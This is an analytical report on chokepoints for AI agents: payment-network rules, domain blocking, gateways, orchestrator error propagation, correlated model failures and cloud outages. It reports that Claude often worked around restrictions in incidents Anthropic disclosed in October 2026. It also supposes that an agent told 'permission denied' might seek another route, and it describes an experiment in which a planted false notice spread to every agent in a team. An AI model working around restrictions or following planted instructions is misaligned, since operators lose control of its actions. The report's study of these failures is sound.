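Park (2016) found in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals* that payment pressure could also limit illegal businesses that rent out attacks to knock websites offline.

### Why the banks cooperate

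The banks acted on complaints because card networks make them pay for their merchants' conduct. A merchant joins a network through an acquirer, the bank that receives card payments on its behalf. Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures Merchant Edition* (2025) requires acquirers to identify a merchant's main owners, confirm that the business is legal, and search a shared list of merchants that other acquirers have dropped. If an acquirer doesn't fix inadequate screening within 30 days, Mastercard can charge it up to $100,000 for each further 30 days, with a maximum of $500,000 in a year.

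After a merchant has joined, the networks count how often its payments go wrong. For online and other remote purchases, Visa (2025) uses the ratio

(fraud reports + disputes) ÷ settled payments

Under rules in force since April 2026, a merchant in the United States, Canada, Europe or the Asia-Pacific region exceeds the limit if this ratio is at least 1.5% and the merchant has at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes in a month. A shop with 100,000 payments and 1,600 such cases exceeds it, with a ratio of 1.6%. *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP)*, a payment company's guide for its customers, gives the fee for repeated breaches as $8 per case, which would be $12,800 for that month. A shop with 10,000 payments and 500 cases has a much higher ratio, 5%, but stays within the limit because it has too few cases. Visa partly compensates for this by applying a stricter limit,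 starting at 0.5%, to the combined ratio of each acquirer's merchants.

This arrangement avoids much of the false-alarm problem that agent gateways face, because it relies on customers, who recognise a charge they never made or a parcel that never came. But they may complain only weeks later, and a customer who is happy with a fake watch won't complain at all. Sellers can also keep the number of disputes down. McCoy and colleagues cite research on fake antivirus companies that handled refund requests so that disputes stayed just below the level that would attract attention. Brand owners made undercover purchases and caught sellers who hadn't been identified from the dispute figures.

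Mastercard has since tightened the deadlines for investigating suspected scams. Cartis Payments' *The burden is shifting. Do we applaud or condemn Mastercard?* lists warning signs that acquirers must investigate within 72 hours, such as a meaningful drop in the share of payments that banks approve. The rule took full effect on 24 July 2026. According to Corepay's *Mastercard’s New Scam Merchant Rules in 2026*, a processor that confirms a scam must stop the merchant's Mastercard payments immediately.

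When an acquirer drops a merchant for one of the specified reasons, it must add the merchant to the shared list within five days, and the entry stays for five years. One reason is excessive disputes, which The Green Sheet, a payments trade magazine, describes as a rate above 1.5% and at least $5,000 in disputed Mastercard payments over three months. The list serves as a warning to other acquirers, which may still accept a merchant on it. A merchant listed by mistake generally depends on the acquirer that listed it to admit the error. Mastercard requires acquirers to answer removal requests within 30 days and forbids them to threaten merchants with listing to collect minor debts.

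The incentives still need outside support, because a processor earns fees on bad merchants until something goes wrong. PYMNTS's *FTC Blocks Humboldt From High-Risk Merchants in $12 Million Settlement* (2026) reports that the processor Humboldt Merchant Services settled with the US Federal Trade Commission in September 2026, agreeing to pay $12 million and losing the right to serve high-risk merchants. PYMNTS's *Nuvei Case Turns Chargebacks Into an FTC Warning Sign* (2026) says two of the agency's cases make it more important for processors to know about merchants before approving them.

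### Blocking a domain name

The domain name system translates a name, such as that of the seal supplier's website, into the numerical address of a computer. The plant's purchasing agent sends the name to a resolver, a server that an internet provider, a company or a public service may run. If the resolver has no stored answer, it queries a root server to find which registry manages the name's ending, such as .com. The registry refers the resolver to the name server for that domain, which supplies the address.

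A registrar or registry can withdraw a name for everyone, or point it to a server that investigators control. A resolver can withhold a name's address or return a different one, but this affects only its own users, who can often switch to another resolver in their settings.

The response to the Conficker worm in 2009 was an unusually large attempt to use this power. Conficker had infected millions of Windows computers, which generated 250 new domain names every day and tried to contact them for instructions, so the worm's operators needed to register only one. Microsoft, security researchers and ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names, formed a group that calculated the names in advance and registered or blocked them first.

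The operators then released a version that generated 50,000 names a day under more than 100 different endings, so the group needed registries around the world to deal with about 1.5 million names a month. Each infected computer tried only 500 names a day, or 1% of the list, so each name the group missed could let the operators reach about 1% of the infected computers that day. The registries largely kept the operators from using the names. But in April 2009 the operators sent out an update through direct connections between infected computers, a method that needed no domain names. Millions of computers also stayed infected, because blocking a name doesn't remove the worm.

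A protective resolver blocks names for one group of users. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has offered such a service to public bodies since 2017. It checks each requested name against lists of malicious domains and does not translate a match, so a hospital employee who clicks on a fraudulent link gets no page. The centre can also warn the hospital if one of its computers keeps requesting a malicious name. In the service's early years, the centre reported that it blocked tens of millions of requests a year. This count is a poor measure of the harm prevented, because one infected computer can repeat a request thousands of times a day and an attacker can move to a name that isn't yet on the list.

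Blocking a domain can also harm uninvolved people, because many sites may share it. In 2011, while investigating child abuse images, US authorities seized a domain that the service FreeDNS shared among its users. The seizure replaced about 84,000 unrelated sites with a notice that linked them to the crime. In 2014 a court let Microsoft take control of domains belonging to No-IP, another provider, to stop malware. Microsoft intended to let harmless traffic through, but its servers couldn't handle the load, and No-IP said that millions of its users' addresses stopped working. Payment companies have also made disputed decisions to exclude customers, sometimes under political pressure.

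### When closing an account hurts

A little arithmetic explains why sellers feared for their merchant accounts and not for their domain names. Suppose a seller earns *p* dollars a day while a service works, and the service lasts *L* days before someone closes it. Replacing it costs *C* dollars and takes *D* days, during which the seller earns nothing. The average daily profit is then

(*pL* − *C*) ÷ (*L* + *D*)

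A seller who earns $2,000 a day would still average about $1,985 if each domain name lasted only one day and a new one cost $1 and took ten minutes to set up. If each merchant account lasted 30 days, and replacing it cost $50,000 in forfeited money and took two weeks, the seller would average only $227 a day. If investigators found each account after 20 days, the seller would lose money. Persistence mattered so much in the software campaign because each quick follow-up complaint reduced *L*.

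The formula covers two of the conditions for an effective chokepoint, which are that it has few substitutes and is slow to replace. Somebody also has to recognise the wrongdoing and have a reason to act on it. A brand owner could confirm that software sold under its name was fake by buying a copy, and it had a reason to act because it was losing sales to the counterfeiters. The acquirer had no such interest, but the network could fine it. Registrars faced weaker pressure, and Levchenko and colleagues describe efforts to make them cooperate as slow and fraught with politics.

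### How the layers of an agent system compare

These conditions matter most for people who want to misuse agents, since they will look for another route. A gateway that holds all the keys can stop an agent that only makes mistakes inside the bottling plant, because the agent isn't trying to avoid the gateway. Someone who runs agents to commit fraud can choose which gateway to use, or use none.

| Layer | Replacement after a block | Who would recognise misuse |
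|---|---|---|
| Model router | Minutes, through another router, a provider or a model on the user's own machine | The operator, if it reads the traffic |
| A company's tool gateway | Slow for the company's own agents if it holds the only keys; irrelevant to outsiders | The company and its suppliers |
| Agent ID | Minutes if anyone can create one; much longer if it requires a verified person or company | The people and services that deal with the agent |
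| Card used for an agent's purchases | Minutes to days, depending on the bank | The cardholder and the bank |
| Merchant account | Days to weeks, often with money forfeited | Customers, brand owners and the bank |

Model routers are the weakest of these chokepoints against a determined user. Xie and colleagues point out that an unmodified program can switch providers by changing only the address it sends requests to, so banning a fraudster from a router delays them about as long as blocking their domain name would. Routers could share a list of banned customers, as acquirers do, but the list would not cover publicly available models. A router's operator also has less reason to act than a brand owner, because fraud committed with a model usually harms somebody else. The operator also has to infer the purpose of a request from text that may look ordinary.

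Agent IDs could become stronger chokepoints if they were hard to replace. Chan and colleagues warn that anonymity allows Sybil attacks, in which one person creates many false identities. If the plant's supplier blocks an anonymous agent, the agent's owner can return under a new ID. Linking each ID to a legal person would let the supplier block the owner too. The card networks' shared list similarly records the people behind a merchant.

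Making identities harder to obtain raises their price but may not stop criminals from buying them. Google (2015) studied how criminals registered accounts in bulk and was able to raise the black-market price of its own accounts by 30–40%. A ten-cent account would then cost three or four cents more. This could ruin a spammer with thin margins but would hardly deter a fraudster who expects to steal hundreds of dollars with each account.

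Merchant accounts would still be a useful place to stop agents that sell fake goods or run fraudulent shops, because those agents need a way to receive money. They offer no control over an agent that breaks into a computer or files a false police tip, because neither act involves paying a merchant.

### Payment schemes for agents

Visa, Mastercard and Google have introduced schemes for agents that buy things. These are meant to extend payment controls to the buyer's side, where a merchant may otherwise be unable to tell an authorised agent from a fraudulent program.

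Mastercard launched Agent Pay in April 2025. It registers agents and gives them substitute card numbers, each tied to one agent and the permissions its user has given it. If the plant's purchasing agent misbehaved, the bank could cancel that agent's number and leave the company's card working. Visa announced a similar programme, Intelligent Commerce, in the same month, and added the Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025. The protocol has approved agents add a digital signature to their requests to a shop, and the shop can check the signature against a published key. Each signature is valid only briefly and only for a specific shop, so a thief who copies it can't use it elsewhere.

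Google's Agent Payments Protocol, from September 2025, is a shared format, not a payment network. It records the user's permission in signed documents called mandates. A cart mandate fixes the items and price the user has approved. An intent mandate lets the agent buy later without asking again, within limits such as "one pump seal for under $500". If the agent ordered ten seals, the seller or the bank could check the order against the mandate and reject the order.

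These checks establish which agent is buying and what its user authorised, but not whether the purchase is sensible. An attacker who tricked the plant's agent into buying a useless $480 seal from a fraudulent shop could stay within the mandate, and every signature would be valid. The mandate would at least give investigators a reliable record of who had agreed to what.

There is little public evidence yet of how well the schemes work. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Says Cards Will Power the Prompt Economy* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Mastercard predicted that purchases by agents would increase demand for its fraud protection and dispute services. Mastercard sells those services, so it has a commercial interest in the forecast. PYMNTS's *Mastercard* (2026), based on an interview with a company executive in September, describes shopping by agents as nearing "an awkward transition point in its adoption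 cycle". A week later, Mastercard added more trust and risk services to Agent Pay, as PYMNTS's *Mastercard Deploys New Risk Insights to Support Agentic Payments* (2026) reports. The new products show that the company expects a market, but testing the scheme would require comparing fraud and dispute rates for agents' purchases with those for ordinary online purchases.

Disputes may also become a less reliable signal when agents do the buying. Visa's ratio counts a disputed payment against the merchant and its acquirer, even if the buyer's agent made the mistake. Suppose the seal supplier has 100,000 online sales a month and 1,000 fraud reports and disputes, a ratio of 1%. If faulty agents place 600 more orders and their owners dispute the charges, the ratio rises to about 1.6% and the supplier exceeds Visa's limit, even though it shipped what the agents ordered.

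## Does a shared hub contain faults or spread them?

A shared hub can stop errors that start in the agents around it from spreading if it checks their work before passing it on, but its own errors and breakdowns reach everyone connected to it. Experiments with orchestrators show both effects inside single teams of agents. Few experiments cover gateways that serve many firms, but simple probability shows the benefits and drawbacks of sharing one.

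### Errors that start with a worker

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared five arrangements: a single agent, agents that work separately and pool their answers, agents that debate one another, agents under an orchestrator, and a hybrid in which an orchestrator's workers can also message each other. All five had the same tools, prompts and token budget, and were tested with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The first version of the paper covered 180 combinations of model, arrangement and task set, and a revision covered 260. They report that separate agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 7.8 for debating agents, 5.1 for the hybrid and 4.4 for agents under an orchestrator.

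These factors come from execution traces, the step-by-step records of each run, and the revision treats failed tasks as a separate measure. The first version defined the factors as a team's probability of failure divided by a single agent's. That can't be right, because the single agent failed 53.4% of the time, and nothing can fail 17 times as often as that. Separate agents failed 63.0% of the time and orchestrated teams 53.7%, so the ratios are only 1.18 and 1.01. Fewer errors spread through the orchestrated teams while they worked, but on average those teams finished no more tasks than one agent working alone.

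The orchestrator helps by comparing the workers' results before combining them. If one of the bottling plant's agents identifies a 40 mm seal and another finds a supplier for a 45 mm one, the orchestrator can notice the mismatch because it has both answers, whereas two separate agents would each carry on. In the experiments, the rate at which agents left out information they needed fell from a baseline of 16–25% to 8.3% under an orchestrator, and self-contradictions fell from 12–19% to 9.1%. Accumulated numerical errors fell less, from 21–24% to 18.3%, perhaps because a wrong figure can look as plausible to the orchestrator as to the worker.

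This checking adds work. An orchestrated team took 27.7 turns, compared with 7.2 for a single agent, and whether the extra work improved results depended on the task. In financial analysis, where agents can study revenue and costs in parallel, orchestration raised the success rate from 35% to 63%. In a Minecraft planning task, where each step changes the materials available for the next, it lowered the success rate from 57% to 28%. The paper's first version also reported that errors did more damage when agents had more tools, which would have been a concern for gateways that offer hundreds. That effect was no longer statistically significant in the revision, which added two task sets.

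### When the orchestrator is wrong

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how an error spreads in six widely used software frameworks for agent teams. They planted a plausible but outdated notice, which said that a data source had moved, in the instructions of the agent that started the work. In five of the frameworks, every agent ended up relying on the notice, including in teams that had a reviewer. In LangGraph, which the researchers set up around a supervisor, the error had spread widely by the second step.

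The error spread much further from the hub than from a worker. When the team planted it in the hub of two such frameworks, it reached 100% of the agents, compared with 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI when they planted it in a worker.

In their mathematical model, an agent that relies on the error has a chance *β* in each round of passing it to any agent that reads its output. For teams with a hub, the best fit was *β* = 0.67, with no recovery. If the hub is wrong, the chance that a given worker has adopted the error after *t* rounds is therefore

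1 − (1 − *β*)^*t*

which is 67% after one round, 89% after two and 96% after three. Taken literally, the same model also predicts that a worker's error would usually reach the hub within a round or two and then spread to everyone. The low figures for workers suggest that the supervisors rejected most of the errors that came up to them, which the model leaves out.

These results are compatible with those of Kim and colleagues because an orchestrator can check a worker's claim against other evidence, but it sends out its own mistakes as instructions, which models are trained to follow. The experiment may exaggerate the danger somewhat, since the planted notice was in the starting agent's system-level instructions, where an agent has least reason to doubt it. Other agents might be more likely to resist a mistake the orchestrator made itself.

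A hub can reduce the average number of mistakes while making it more likely that the whole team fails at once. Suppose ten workers each independently make a serious mistake in 5% of jobs. Without a hub, they average 0.5 mistakes per job, and the chance that all ten go wrong on the same job is about one in ten trillion. Now add a hub that catches 80% of the workers' mistakes but misdirects all ten in 1% of jobs. The average falls to about 0.2 mistakes per job, but the whole team now goes wrong in one job out of a hundred. Someone who mainly fears losing a whole job may therefore not want the hub, despite the lower average.

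Adding a reviewer to the team doesn't necessarily help, because the reviewer often works from the same contaminated material. Reid and colleagues describe a related problem, conformity bias, in which agents reinforce one another's errors instead of evaluating them independently. Intervening early helps more. When Xie, Zhu and colleagues intervened at the second step, the team had produced one round of work based on the error, compared with 3.9 rounds by the sixth step.

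A hub's checks can also get worse during a job. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) grouped failed runs by how the agents were connected and found that each arrangement had a different typical failure. Centralised teams tended to fail at verification, as the hub's standard gradually diverged from what its workers were doing. For example, an orchestrator might still check for the cheapest seal after the plant has asked for the fastest delivery.

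A second route for information can make up for a hub that loses some of it, but only if that route also carries what was lost. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) introduced communication faults into agent teams and found that a flat arrangement, which had an extra branch between agents, survived more of them than a sequence or a hierarchy did. The advantage appeared mainly when faults hit the evidence agents were handing over, which the extra branch also carried. When the fault hit the original request, before the branch had received anything useful, success rates differed by no more than 0.5%.

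If the orchestrator crashes, the workers may still function, but nothing is left to assign or combine their work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore gives orchestrator failures a larger "blast radius" than worker failures. In *PANDA* (2026), a design for agent teams, another agent keeps a saved copy of the job so that a new orchestrator can take over.

### A thousand gateways or one

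When a hosted gateway fails, the damage extends beyond one job. Sharing a gateway leaves average downtime unchanged but makes the outages simultaneous. If 1,000 firms each run a gateway that is down 0.1% of the time, at unrelated moments, an average of one firm is without its agents at any given time. If they share one gateway that is down equally often, all 1,000 lose their agents at the same time, for a total of about 8.8 hours a year.

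Whether this is worse depends on how harm grows with the number of firms affected. If ten outages do exactly ten times the harm of one, sharing makes no difference. But simultaneous outages do extra harm, because no supplier can stand in for another. One simple way to represent this is to let harm grow with the square of the number down, *N*. For *n* separate gateways, each down a fraction *p* of the time, the average of *N*² is

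*np*(1 − *p*) + (*np*)²

With *n* = 1,000 and *p* = 0.001, expected harm is about 2 for separate gateways. For the shared gateway it is 0.001 × 1,000² = 1,000, or 500 times as much. The square is an assumption, and the gap is smaller if harm grows more slowly. With a power of 1.5, expected harm is about 1.4 for separate gateways and 32 for the shared one.

A specialist company with engineers on call at night should run a more reliable gateway than a bottling plant can. The comparison so far was based on the hosted service being no more reliable than the gateways it replaces. If the firms' own gateways work 99% of the time and the hosted one works 99.99% of the time, switching to the hosted one cuts each firm's expected downtime from about 88 hours a year to 53 minutes.

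| Harm grows with | 1,000 separate gateways, 99% available | One shared gateway, 99.99% available |
|---|---|---|
| The number of firms down | 10 | 0.1 |
| The square of that number | 110 | 100 |
| The cube of that number | about 1,300 | 100,000 |

On the middle measure, the hosted gateway and the private gateways are nearly equal, although the hosted gateway fails a hundredth as often. For a large group of firms, a hub breaks even on that measure when the fraction of time it is down is roughly the square of a private gateway's, plus a small term that shrinks as the group grows. An excellent hub can break even with private gateways that work 99% of the time. If the private gateways work 99.9% of the time, the hub can be down for only about 63 seconds a year. Sharing is therefore easiest to justify for firms that would run a gateway badly themselves.

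Failing together can even be an advantage for firms that depend on one another. The plant's order goes through only if its gateway and the supplier's are both working. If the firms use separate gateways, each down 0.1% of the time, the order is blocked about 0.2% of the time. If they share one such gateway, the order is blocked 0.1% of the time. For a job that passes through ten firms, the figures are about 1% with separate gateways and 0.1% with a shared one. The case against sharing is strongest for firms that would otherwise stand in for each other, such as competing suppliers or neighbouring hospitals.

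### What a spare gateway buys

An obvious way to deal with an unreliable gateway is to add a second one. If each is down 0.1% of the time and they fail independently, both are down at the same time 0.001 × 0.001, or one millionth, of the time. That is about 32 seconds a year, compared with 8.8 hours for one gateway.

The calculation depends almost entirely on the word "independent". Suppose 10% of each gateway's downtime has a common cause, such as a faulty update that the company installs on both, an expired certificate that both use, or a failure of the cloud region where both run. Reliability engineers often represent this by splitting a component's downtime *p* into a common share *c* and a separate share. The downtime of the pair is then

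*cp* + ((1 − *c*)*p*)²

The first term comes to 52.6 minutes a year and the second to about 26 seconds, so the pair is down for about 53 minutes a year, a hundred times the result of the simple calculation. A third gateway with the same weakness would remove most of the 26 seconds but none of the 52.6 minutes. Reducing the common share from 10% to 1% would cut the total to under six minutes. Moving the spare to another cloud provider, or updating the two gateways a day apart, may therefore be a better use of money than adding another spare.

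These are long-run averages, so they can give a misleading picture of any one year. A company might have nine quiet years and then lose both gateways for a whole working day.

The spare also needs enough capacity to carry all the traffic. If two gateways share the traffic and each runs at 60% of capacity, losing one puts the other at 120%, and it may fail as well. The mechanism that switches traffic to the spare can also fail, and if it does so one time in twenty, it adds about 26 minutes of downtime a year.

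Writing the software twice doesn't guarantee independence either. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of a program that different people had written separately from the same specification. Across a million test inputs, several versions failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Some parts of the problem were hard, and different programmers made mistakes in the same places.

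### One model behind many agents

Companies with separate gateways may still use the same AI model. Even without an outage, that model can give all of them the same bad answer.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studied firms that hire from a common pool of candidates, and showed that sharing a system can do harm even if it is more accurate than anything it replaces and nothing unusual happens. Suppose two firms, choosing in random order, each hire one person from a large pool with a single outstanding candidate. A shared algorithm ranks her first 60% of the time and second 12% of the time, while each firm's own recruiters would rank her first 50% of the time.

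If both firms use the algorithm, the first hires the algorithm's top choice and the second hires its runner-up, so one of them hires her 72% of the time. If both use their own recruiters, the second firm gets a fresh chance to spot her when the first misses her, so one of them hires her 50% + 50% × 50% = 75% of the time. The firms do worse with the better tool because they both make the same mistake. Neither firm gains if it alone goes back to its recruiters, because it would then hire her 35% of the time, slightly less than the 36% it gets when both use the algorithm.

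The effect in this example is small, and some later work suggests that it often is. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets a limit on the total loss in one kind of hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that a shared system can be very good if it combines many independent assessments. If the firms averaged all their recruiters' estimates, they would all have the same ranking, but it would contain more information than any of them had alone. On this view, monoculture does harm when it discards independent information, which a shared system doesn't have to do. The argument gives some support to model routers, which could in principle combine answers from many models, but not to routers that just send each request to one model chosen by price.

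A small average loss can still be serious for the people it falls on. If every employer uses the same algorithm, a candidate it misjudges may find no job anywhere. Similarly, a seal supplier could find no buyers if every plant's purchasing agent ran on a model that ranked the supplier's products last.

Markets may partly correct the tendency of agents to make the same choices. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulated a freight market in which AI agents choose the carriers, and prices, capacities and ratings respond to those choices. The agents' choices were extremely similar on the first day, but how long they stayed similar depended on the market's rules. A carrier that everyone chooses fills up or raises its prices, and some agents have to go elsewhere. But it may be unwise to rely on the agents to spread out by themselves. The paper cites an experiment by Ballestero and colleagues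 in which language models kept making similar choices in games that rewarded players for differing, while human players diverged.

### A loss that doesn't shrink with the fleet

Insurers can cover house fires because fires in different towns are mostly unrelated, so the average loss per house is predictable. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Federal Reserve researchers Nagaraj and Lee (2026) proved that a large fleet of agents would not be predictable in the same way if the agents share a model that can fail for all of them at once.

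In their setting, the loss caused by agent *k* is

*L*ₖ = *a*ₖ*J* + *ξ*ₖ

*J* is a common shock, such as a bad model update. It equals *M* with probability *p* and is otherwise zero. The factor *a*ₖ is the agent's exposure to the shock and averages one across the fleet, and *ξ*ₖ is the agent's own bad luck, with average *μ*. The researchers measure risk by expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases, for example the worst 5%. As the fleet grows, the agents' separate bad luck averages out and the shock does not. If *t* is the fraction of cases that count as the worst, the average loss per agent in those cases approaches

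*Mp* ÷ *t* + *μ*

while the ordinary expected loss is *Mp* + *μ*. With a 3% chance of a shock that costs 1 per agent, and separate bad luck that costs 0.15 on average, the expected loss is 0.18. In the worst 5% of cases it is 0.03 ÷ 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.75, whether the fleet has ten thousand agents or ten million.

The proof assumes that the agents' own mishaps are independent, that the shock is no more likely than the fraction *t*, and that its size and probability don't depend on the fleet. All the numbers are illustrative, since nobody has enough records of such failures to estimate them. The theorem shows that a floor exists under these assumptions, but not how high it is for any real group of agents.

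Using several models lowers the floor if their shocks are independent. If the fleet in the example is split evenly between two models, each with its own 3% risk, the loss in the worst 5% of cases falls from 0.75 to about 0.66. With ten models, it falls to about 0.32. The gain from the second model is modest because it also adds a second chance of a shock.

It is doubtful that different models fail independently. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 stock-trading scenarios and removed the part of each response that followed sensibly from the gap between the price and the true value. They then compared what was left. If *σ*² is the variance of this remainder for a typical model and *ρ* is the average correlation between models, the variance for an average of *N* models is

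(1 − *ρ*)*σ*² ÷ *N* + *ρσ*²

A single model had a variance of 0.021. About half of that, 0.010, came from the second term, which adding models cannot reduce. Averaging seven models lowers the variance to about 0.012, while averaging seven independent models would have lowered it to 0.003. More capable models were more alike, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference to how alike they were. The company comparison rests on only 21 pairs, but it is evidence against the idea that using two providers protects a firm from correlated mistakes.

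The same study suggests that agreement is harmful only when the shared view is wrong. In a simulated market, agents with accurate information brought the price closer to the true value, and adding more agents brought it closer still. When every agent received the same false commentary, claiming that the fair-value estimate was 25–30% too high, pricing errors rose to five to seven times the baseline in a market where AI agents had replaced all the random traders. The simulations used a few small or mid-sized models, and commentary in a real market would rarely be so unanimous. But a hub that supplies thousands of agents with the same search results or supplier data can accidentally create a shared view, just as an orchestrator passes a wrong instruction to its whole team.

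Nagaraj and Lee also describe how agents can suffer losses together without sharing a model. If agents partly copy one another, and copy more when conditions are bad, their losses rise together in bad times even if every agent runs on a different model and their individual shocks are independent. In the example above, without any common shock, the average loss is 0.15 when agents ignore each other and 0.30 when each adds half of the others' average loss to its own. If they copy this much 3% of the time and ignore each other otherwise, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases is 0.24, however large the fleet.

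The weak point is the assumption that agents copy more under stress, which the researchers call a conjecture. The evidence they cite is mixed. In a version of a classic herding experiment, language models followed their own information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for financial professionals. But models told to maximise profit started to follow the crowd when doing so was profitable, so the operator's instructions may matter as much as the model.

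The researchers conclude that monitoring cannot remove the floor, and that only reducing shared dependence or removing dangerous abilities in advance can. For irreversible actions, this conclusion assumes that monitoring happens after the action. But a gateway can act beforehand, for example by holding a payment until someone has checked it. The researchers concede that their result weakens in proportion to the probability that a review blocks the harmful action. In a simple case, a check that stopped 90% of the harmful calls would remove 90% of the loss above the unavoidable background. This is a good argument for gateways, but it fails if the gateway's checker uses the same model as the agents and shares its blind spots.

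### Why retries prolong a failure

A hub can stay down after engineers have fixed the original fault, because all the waiting agents send their requests at once. Suppose a shared gateway normally receives 1,000 requests a second and can handle 1,500. If it goes down for ten minutes and the agents hold their requests until it returns, 600,000 requests will be waiting. The gateway can use its spare capacity to clear 500 of these a second, so clearing the queue takes another 20 minutes.

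Most programs give up on a request after a set time and send it again. If each program makes up to four attempts, 1,000 new requests a second can become 4,000. The gateway falls behind and uses much of its capacity to answer requests whose senders have stopped waiting, while those senders add new attempts to the queue. The overload can sustain itself indefinitely, which engineers call a metastable failure. To end it, the operator has to cut the load below what the gateway can handle. If every request still leads to four attempts, that means admitting only 375 new requests a second and turning away more than 60% of normal traffic at a time when customers expect the service to be back.

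Retries also multiply when several layers make them. If an agent, its orchestrator and the model router each make up to four attempts, one request can lead to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 calls to a provider that is already struggling.

Retries by AI agents may be more harmful than retries by ordinary software. A conventional program repeats the same call a fixed number of times, whereas an agent may respond to an error by trying another tool, rewriting its request or starting the job again. Each attempt can also involve a lot of work. If the plant's purchasing agent loses its place in the tenth round and starts over, it repeats up to 95,000 tokens of work. Even a successful retry can do damage. If the supplier received the first order but the confirmation got lost, the agent may buy the seal twice.

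Automatic switching between providers can spread an overload. Suppose a router sends half its traffic to one AI provider and a quarter to each of two others. If the first goes down, the router doubles the traffic it sends to the other two within seconds. If they can't handle the increase, they fail as well, even though they share no software, staff or data centre with the first. Switching that was meant to protect the router's customers has then turned three independent risks into a common-cause failure.

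Spreading out retries can keep them from overloading a hub. If 100,000 agents all wait exactly one minute before trying again, they arrive in the same second. If each waits a random time of up to five minutes, about 333 arrive per second, which is within the gateway's spare capacity of 500 per second. A hub's operator can enforce this by giving each client a different retry time and refusing its requests until then. A thousand separate gateways that all depend on one overloaded provider could not easily coordinate their retries in this way.

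## What have outages of shared services shown?

Several of the largest recent outages of shared services began in software that checks requests or watches for attacks, as a gateway does for agents. The closest precedent for a failing agent gateway is the Google Cloud outage of 12 June 2025. The system that authorises customers' requests crashed in every region within moments, and many of the tools engineers normally use to deal with a crash failed too.

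### A blank field in every region

Google Cloud rents computers, storage and databases to other companies. Before a request reaches one of these services, a system called Service Control checks that the customer is allowed to make it and is within its usage quota. The bottling plant's tool gateway runs much the same checks on an agent's call.

Google had given each region its own copy of Service Control and its own database of rules to guard against a worldwide failure. But because quotas apply worldwide, Google copied every rule change to all regions almost instantly, so the separate copies depended on the same data.

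Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's report, which traces the failure to a new quota check added to Service Control on 29 May. Engineers released the code one region at a time to catch faults early, but it ran only if a rule called for it. No rule did yet, so the release went smoothly without testing the new code. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a rule with unintended blank fields entered the databases and reached every region within seconds. The new code couldn't handle blank fields, so Service Control crashed, restarted, read the same rule and crashed again.

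Engineers found the cause within ten minutes. They had built the new check with an off switch, but it took about 25 minutes to get the switch ready and 40 to apply it everywhere, whereas the faulty rule had spread in seconds. The smaller regions recovered first. In us-central1, one of the largest, full recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. Copies of Service Control there restarted without the randomised waiting times that would have spread out their queries, and they overloaded the rule database. Engineers had to slow the restarts and send some queries to other databases.

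Google's customers had trouble finding out what was wrong. Google's status page depended on the systems that had failed, and the first notice appeared about an hour after the crashes began. GitLab's *Incident Review* (2025) describes the effect on the company, which stores software code and runs automated jobs for programmers. Its services were down or impaired for 2 hours and 56 minutes. GitLab's staff couldn't open a support case because Google's console didn't work. Their own measurements had gaps because they kept the data in Google Cloud. The handbook with their emergency procedures also went offline, and they struggled to remember the right contacts and their customer number. GitLab ran its service in three separate zones so that it could move traffic away from a failure, but the outage affected all three equally.

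Nobody has published a full account of the damage. Google's report gives times but no count of failed requests or affected customers. Ventrata, which handles bookings, warned that some of its clients' online orders and payments weren't going through.

ThousandEyes' *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* (2025) measured the outage from outside Google and found that identical requests failed in different ways. Requests to Fitbit timed out or returned "service unavailable" in some regions and succeeded in others. Spotify kept returning an error meaning the user lacked permission. ThousandEyes infers that some copies of Service Control treated the blank fields as a refusal, but Google's report mentions only crashes and does not confirm this.

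False refusals could cause more trouble for agents than ordinary errors do. The plant's purchasing agent has good reason to wait if it receives "service unavailable", but if it receives "permission denied", it may conclude that the supplier has closed the plant's account and look for another way to get the seal. In the incidents Anthropic disclosed in October 2026, Claude often worked around restrictions.

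The outage also affected some operations much more than others. According to BTW Media's *One Policy, Every Region*, computers that customers were already running mostly kept working, but customers had difficulty inspecting or changing them. If an agent gateway failed this way, an agent could continue a program it had already started while the engineers responsible for the agent couldn't see what it was doing or change its permissions.

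Google promised to spread future rule changes gradually, leaving time to detect errors. A gateway's operator can't do this for every change. When an engineer revokes a stolen credential, she wants every copy of the gateway to refuse it within seconds, because a gradual rollout would give the thief more time to use it. The operator could send revocations quickly and new rules slowly, since a revocation's short, fixed format makes it easier to validate. But a fault in the code that reads revocations could still crash every copy.

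Google also promised that Service Control would let requests through if one of its checks malfunctioned. For a quota check this does little harm, because at worst some customers use more than their share for an hour. Letting unchecked requests through is riskier for a gateway that guards payments.

### The failure reaches an AI gateway

Within minutes, the failure at Google had disabled AI Gateway, a hosted Cloudflare service that forwards calls to AI models. Cloudflare also carries traffic for a large number of websites and sells security services. Hartman and Desai (2025), in *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025*, explain that AI Gateway and many other Cloudflare products keep their settings in a data store called Workers KV. The store ran in every Cloudflare location but relied on a central copy, part of which was stored with an outside cloud provider. Cloudflare had recently removed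 a second storage provider while it redesigned the system, so it had no complete replacement ready.

About 90% of requests to the store failed, and Cloudflare's disruption lasted 2 hours and 28 minutes. AI Gateway's error rate peaked at 97%, and all requests to the AI models that Cloudflare hosts itself failed. A company whose agents called models through AI Gateway could therefore have lost access to a working model because of a blank field in a system run by a provider it had no contract with.

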